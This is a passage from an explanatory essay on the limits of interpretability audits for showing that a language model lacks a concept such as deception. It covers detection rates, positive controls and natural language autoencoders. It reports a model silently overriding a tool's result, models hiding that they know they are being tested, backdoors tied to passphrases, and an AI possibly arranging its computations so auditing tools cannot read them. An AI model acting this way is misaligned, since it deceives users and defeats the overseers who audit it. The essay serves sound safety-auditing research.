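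The failures to recover a concept are even more relevant to absence claims. In the SAE audit, the detector found no sign of Monet's style after any of the six erasure methods. But the brushwork of Monet, Van Gogh and Kirchner returned when Shi and colleagues used a simpler method, adding the average difference between the original model's activations on the paired prompts without choosing any latents. They therefore treat a null result as specific to the direction, location and strength they tested.

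Better reconstruction did not make the audit more sensitive. In a check on one case, Shi and colleagues degraded the SAE so that its explained variance fell from 0.78 to 0.47, and recovery did not change. The formula for the intervention shows why this is possible:

$$h' = h+\alpha\,\sigma\odot\left(W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\pi\right).$$

Here $h$ is the edited model's activation, $\pi$ is the original model's average response on the chosen latents, $\alpha$ is the strength, and $\sigma$ rescales each coordinate. The formula omits the SAE's reconstruction of $h$ because the method leaves the SAE's error in place. The method's success depends only on whether the chosen decoder vectors point in a useful direction, which explained variance does not measure.

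### The debate over proving a negative

Neel Nanda, a co-author of the 2024 transcoder study, argued in 2025 that rigorously proving the absence of deception in a network seems extremely hard. Tools such as SAEs and transcoders miss things, and there is no ground truth to check them against. Nobody knows whether people would have to understand 90% of a network or 99.99%. He is more optimistic about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned, but thinks a failure to find misalignment "tells us little".

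He still values interpretability as one layer of defence among several. Behavioural tests also have deep flaws, since a model may recognise a test and behave well as a result. A method that often misses problems is useful if it catches some that other methods miss. For example, a probe that uses little compute could run all the time and trigger a more compute-intensive check when it detects something.

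One reply to Nanda was that people who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out any deception in the rest. In the terms used here, they would deploy the replacement model instead of the network, so nobody would have to show that the unexplained part is harmless. Nanda answered that a reconstruction could still carry unwanted information in the exact values of its latents, or in latents that do not mean what people think. Current surrogates are also far too inaccurate to replace a network.

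Peng and colleagues recommend SAEs for discovering unknown concepts and list auditing among the applications, but they acknowledge that SAEs may be less effective for acting on known concepts. An auditor who asks whether a model represents deception already has a concept in mind, so a probe on the raw activations may be the better tool. Finding out what else is in the model requires something like an SAE. Even then, Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that an inactive latent does not mean the information is absent.

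### Reading activations as text

Anthropic's recent audits have relied partly on a different kind of tool, the natural language autoencoder. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description, with a reward for accurate reconstruction. The method has no fixed list of latents, so it avoids what they call the unpredictable coverage gaps of SAEs.

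Auditors used the method before the release of Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the user not being a native English speaker well before it switched languages. This led the auditors to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. In another case, a code tool returned 492 for a sum, but the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance, and an attribution graph supported this.

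Both findings are positive and have independent support, but negative findings are harder to check. The descriptions often make false claims about the input, so auditors give more weight to broad themes and to claims that recur over several tokens. The reconstructions also leave 20% to 40% of the variance at one layer unexplained.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried to detect when Opus 4.6 believes it is being tested but does not say so. Nobody can observe the model's belief directly, so they checked whether their method's results changed as expected. The method detected such awareness more often in test transcripts than in ordinary use, and less often after they made the tests more realistic. It flagged only 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's own coding work, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

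These checks show that the method responds to the right thing, but they don't measure how often it misses. The method reads 50 random tokens from each transcript. If the model represented the concept at only 1% of tokens, the sample would miss all of them with probability $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%. A transcript with no flagged tokens is therefore weak evidence that the model never represented the concept.

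In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term goal of fully understanding how networks work. The team now concentrates on research that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading that reasoning alone may catch less. Another is the need to investigate real incidents of misbehaviour. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

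Enumerative safety depends on a complete list of features, and two of the main teams that might have produced one now focus on other goals. Their change of priorities does not show that a complete explanation is impossible.

### What a failed search does to the odds

A simple calculation shows how much a failed search should change an auditor's mind. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose that before the search there is a 20% chance that the network has the concept. If the concept is present, the search finds it 60% of the time, which is about the share of London boroughs that had a latent in Anthropic's search. If the concept is absent, the search still reports it 5% of the time. By Bayes' rule,

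$$P(\text{present}\mid\text{nothing found})=\frac{0.2\times 0.4}{0.2\times 0.4+0.8\times 0.95}=\frac{0.08}{0.84}\approx 9.5\%.$$

Finding nothing roughly halves the probability from 20%, while a positive result raises it to $0.12/0.16=75\%$. This is one reason the same tool can be useful for finding problems but poor at ruling them out.

The chance that the concept is present after a search finds nothing also depends on the starting probability. The table gives this chance, assuming the same 5% rate of false alarms.

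| Probability before the search | 60% detection | 90% detection | 99% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 20% | 9.5% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 29.6% | 9.5% | 1.0% |

An auditor who starts with a 1% probability that the network has the concept will end below 1% when a search finds nothing, whatever the quality of the search, so the conclusion reflects the starting assumption more than the network.

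To get from 20% to below 1%, the detection rate $d$ must satisfy

$$\frac{0.2(1-d)}{0.2(1-d)+0.76}<0.01,$$

which requires $d$ to be above about 96.2%. Auditors can test for this with positive controls. If the true detection rate were only 96.2%, the chance of finding all of $n$ independent controls would be $0.962^n$. This falls below 5% at $n=77$. So 77 controls without a miss would give 95% confidence that the detection rate is high enough. If the search misses one control, the auditors need 122 in total.

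Few published tests come close to this. Wu and Che found the planted objective in all six of their runs, but that result is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 61%, since $0.61^6\approx 0.05$.

Adding a different kind of test can help more than improving one search. Suppose a behavioural test detects the concept 70% of the time, also with 5% false alarms, and its misses are independent of the surrogate's. If both find nothing, the probability that the concept is present falls from 20% to 3.2%. Nanda hopes to get this benefit from several imperfect layers of defence. The benefit is smaller if both methods tend to miss the same concepts, for example because neither uses the input that triggers them.

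### Choosing the controls

A set of 77 controls measures the detection rate for concepts like those controls. Suppose each control occurs on one token in 10,000, while the target occurs on one in 10 million. In a surrogate with 131,000 working latents, frequency times the number of latents is 13 for the controls and 0.013 for the target. If the surrogate follows the pattern Anthropic found in its SAEs, nearly every control will have a latent and the target almost certainly will not, so detecting all 77 controls would give no useful information about the target.

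The controls should also resemble the target concept in form. A search that finds concepts tied to particular words, such as city names and chemical elements, may fail for "this reply will deceive the user", which depends on how the reply relates to what the model represents as true.

Auditors need evidence from outside the surrogate that each control concept is present in the network. If they pick controls by browsing the surrogate's latents, the search will find them all. Picking concepts that a linear probe can read leaves out the ones the network stores nonlinearly. The 32 boroughs also provide less information than 32 unrelated concepts would, because they tend to appear in similar texts, and a surrogate trained on few such texts may miss many of them together.

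Planted concepts are a partial solution. One team can train a model to pursue a hidden aim, and another can search for it without knowing what it is. The second team should decide in advance how many latents it will inspect and what will count as a match, because people who know that a concept is present may search harder for it. Even then, a concept recently trained into a model on thousands of examples may be easier to find than one that arose by itself.

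### Concepts that someone has hidden

The calculation is not valid if a person or the model itself has deliberately hidden the concept, because nobody has tried to hide the controls. An attacker could, for example, tie the concept to a secret passphrase. Nanda also raises the possibility that a capable AI could learn to arrange its internal computations so that a particular tool cannot read them.

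In the worst case, the search would report a hidden concept only as often as it reports an absent one, which is 5% of the time. Finding nothing would then leave the probability at 20%. The search would still find all 77 controls, so they would not reveal the problem.

Auditors may not know whether a concept is likely to be hidden. Suppose a search never misses an ordinary concept but detects a hidden one only 5% of the time. For a search that finds nothing to lower their estimate that the concept is present from 20% to below 1%, auditors would need to believe that the chance of hiding, if the concept is present, is below about 4%. Controls chosen from ordinary concepts cannot justify that belief. Controls that a separate team has tried to hide would be more informative, though they cover only the methods of hiding that the team thought of.

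### What a negative report should state

Lamsiyah and colleagues list weak, moderate and stronger evidence for four kinds of claim about SAE latents, such as what a latent means or what it does in the network. All four are positive claims. A report that a network lacks a concept needs some further information:

- **Sense of absence.** Did the researchers fail to find a labelled latent, a readable direction or an effect on behaviour? Each supports a different claim, and none covers every possible input.
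- **Inputs.** Readers need to know the texts, languages and prompt formats, and how often the concept should have been active in them. The A-MEM result shows how much a change of prompt can matter.
- **Surrogate.** The report should give its type, layers, number of working latents, sparsity and training text, and say whether other seeds or designs gave the same answer. It should also explain how the researchers chose and labelled latents.
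- **Error share.** An average over ordinary text is not enough. The useful figure is the error on inputs where the concept should matter, along with the share of influence that comes from error nodes in any graphs.
- **Controls.** The number of positive controls is of little use without the number missed, the rate of false alarms, and a comparison of the controls with the target in frequency and form.
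- **Probes and behavioural tests.** Results from the raw activations and from the model's behaviour belong next to the search, including any that contradict it.

Contradictory results can help identify the sense in which something is absent. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, the researchers asked models to continue a story by introducing an animal. For some models, a probe at the end of the prompt could predict the animal fairly well. But when the researchers replaced all the activations at that position with those from a prompt that led to a different animal, the models switched to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases. The probe could detect the information at that position, but the models seem to have made little use of it there.
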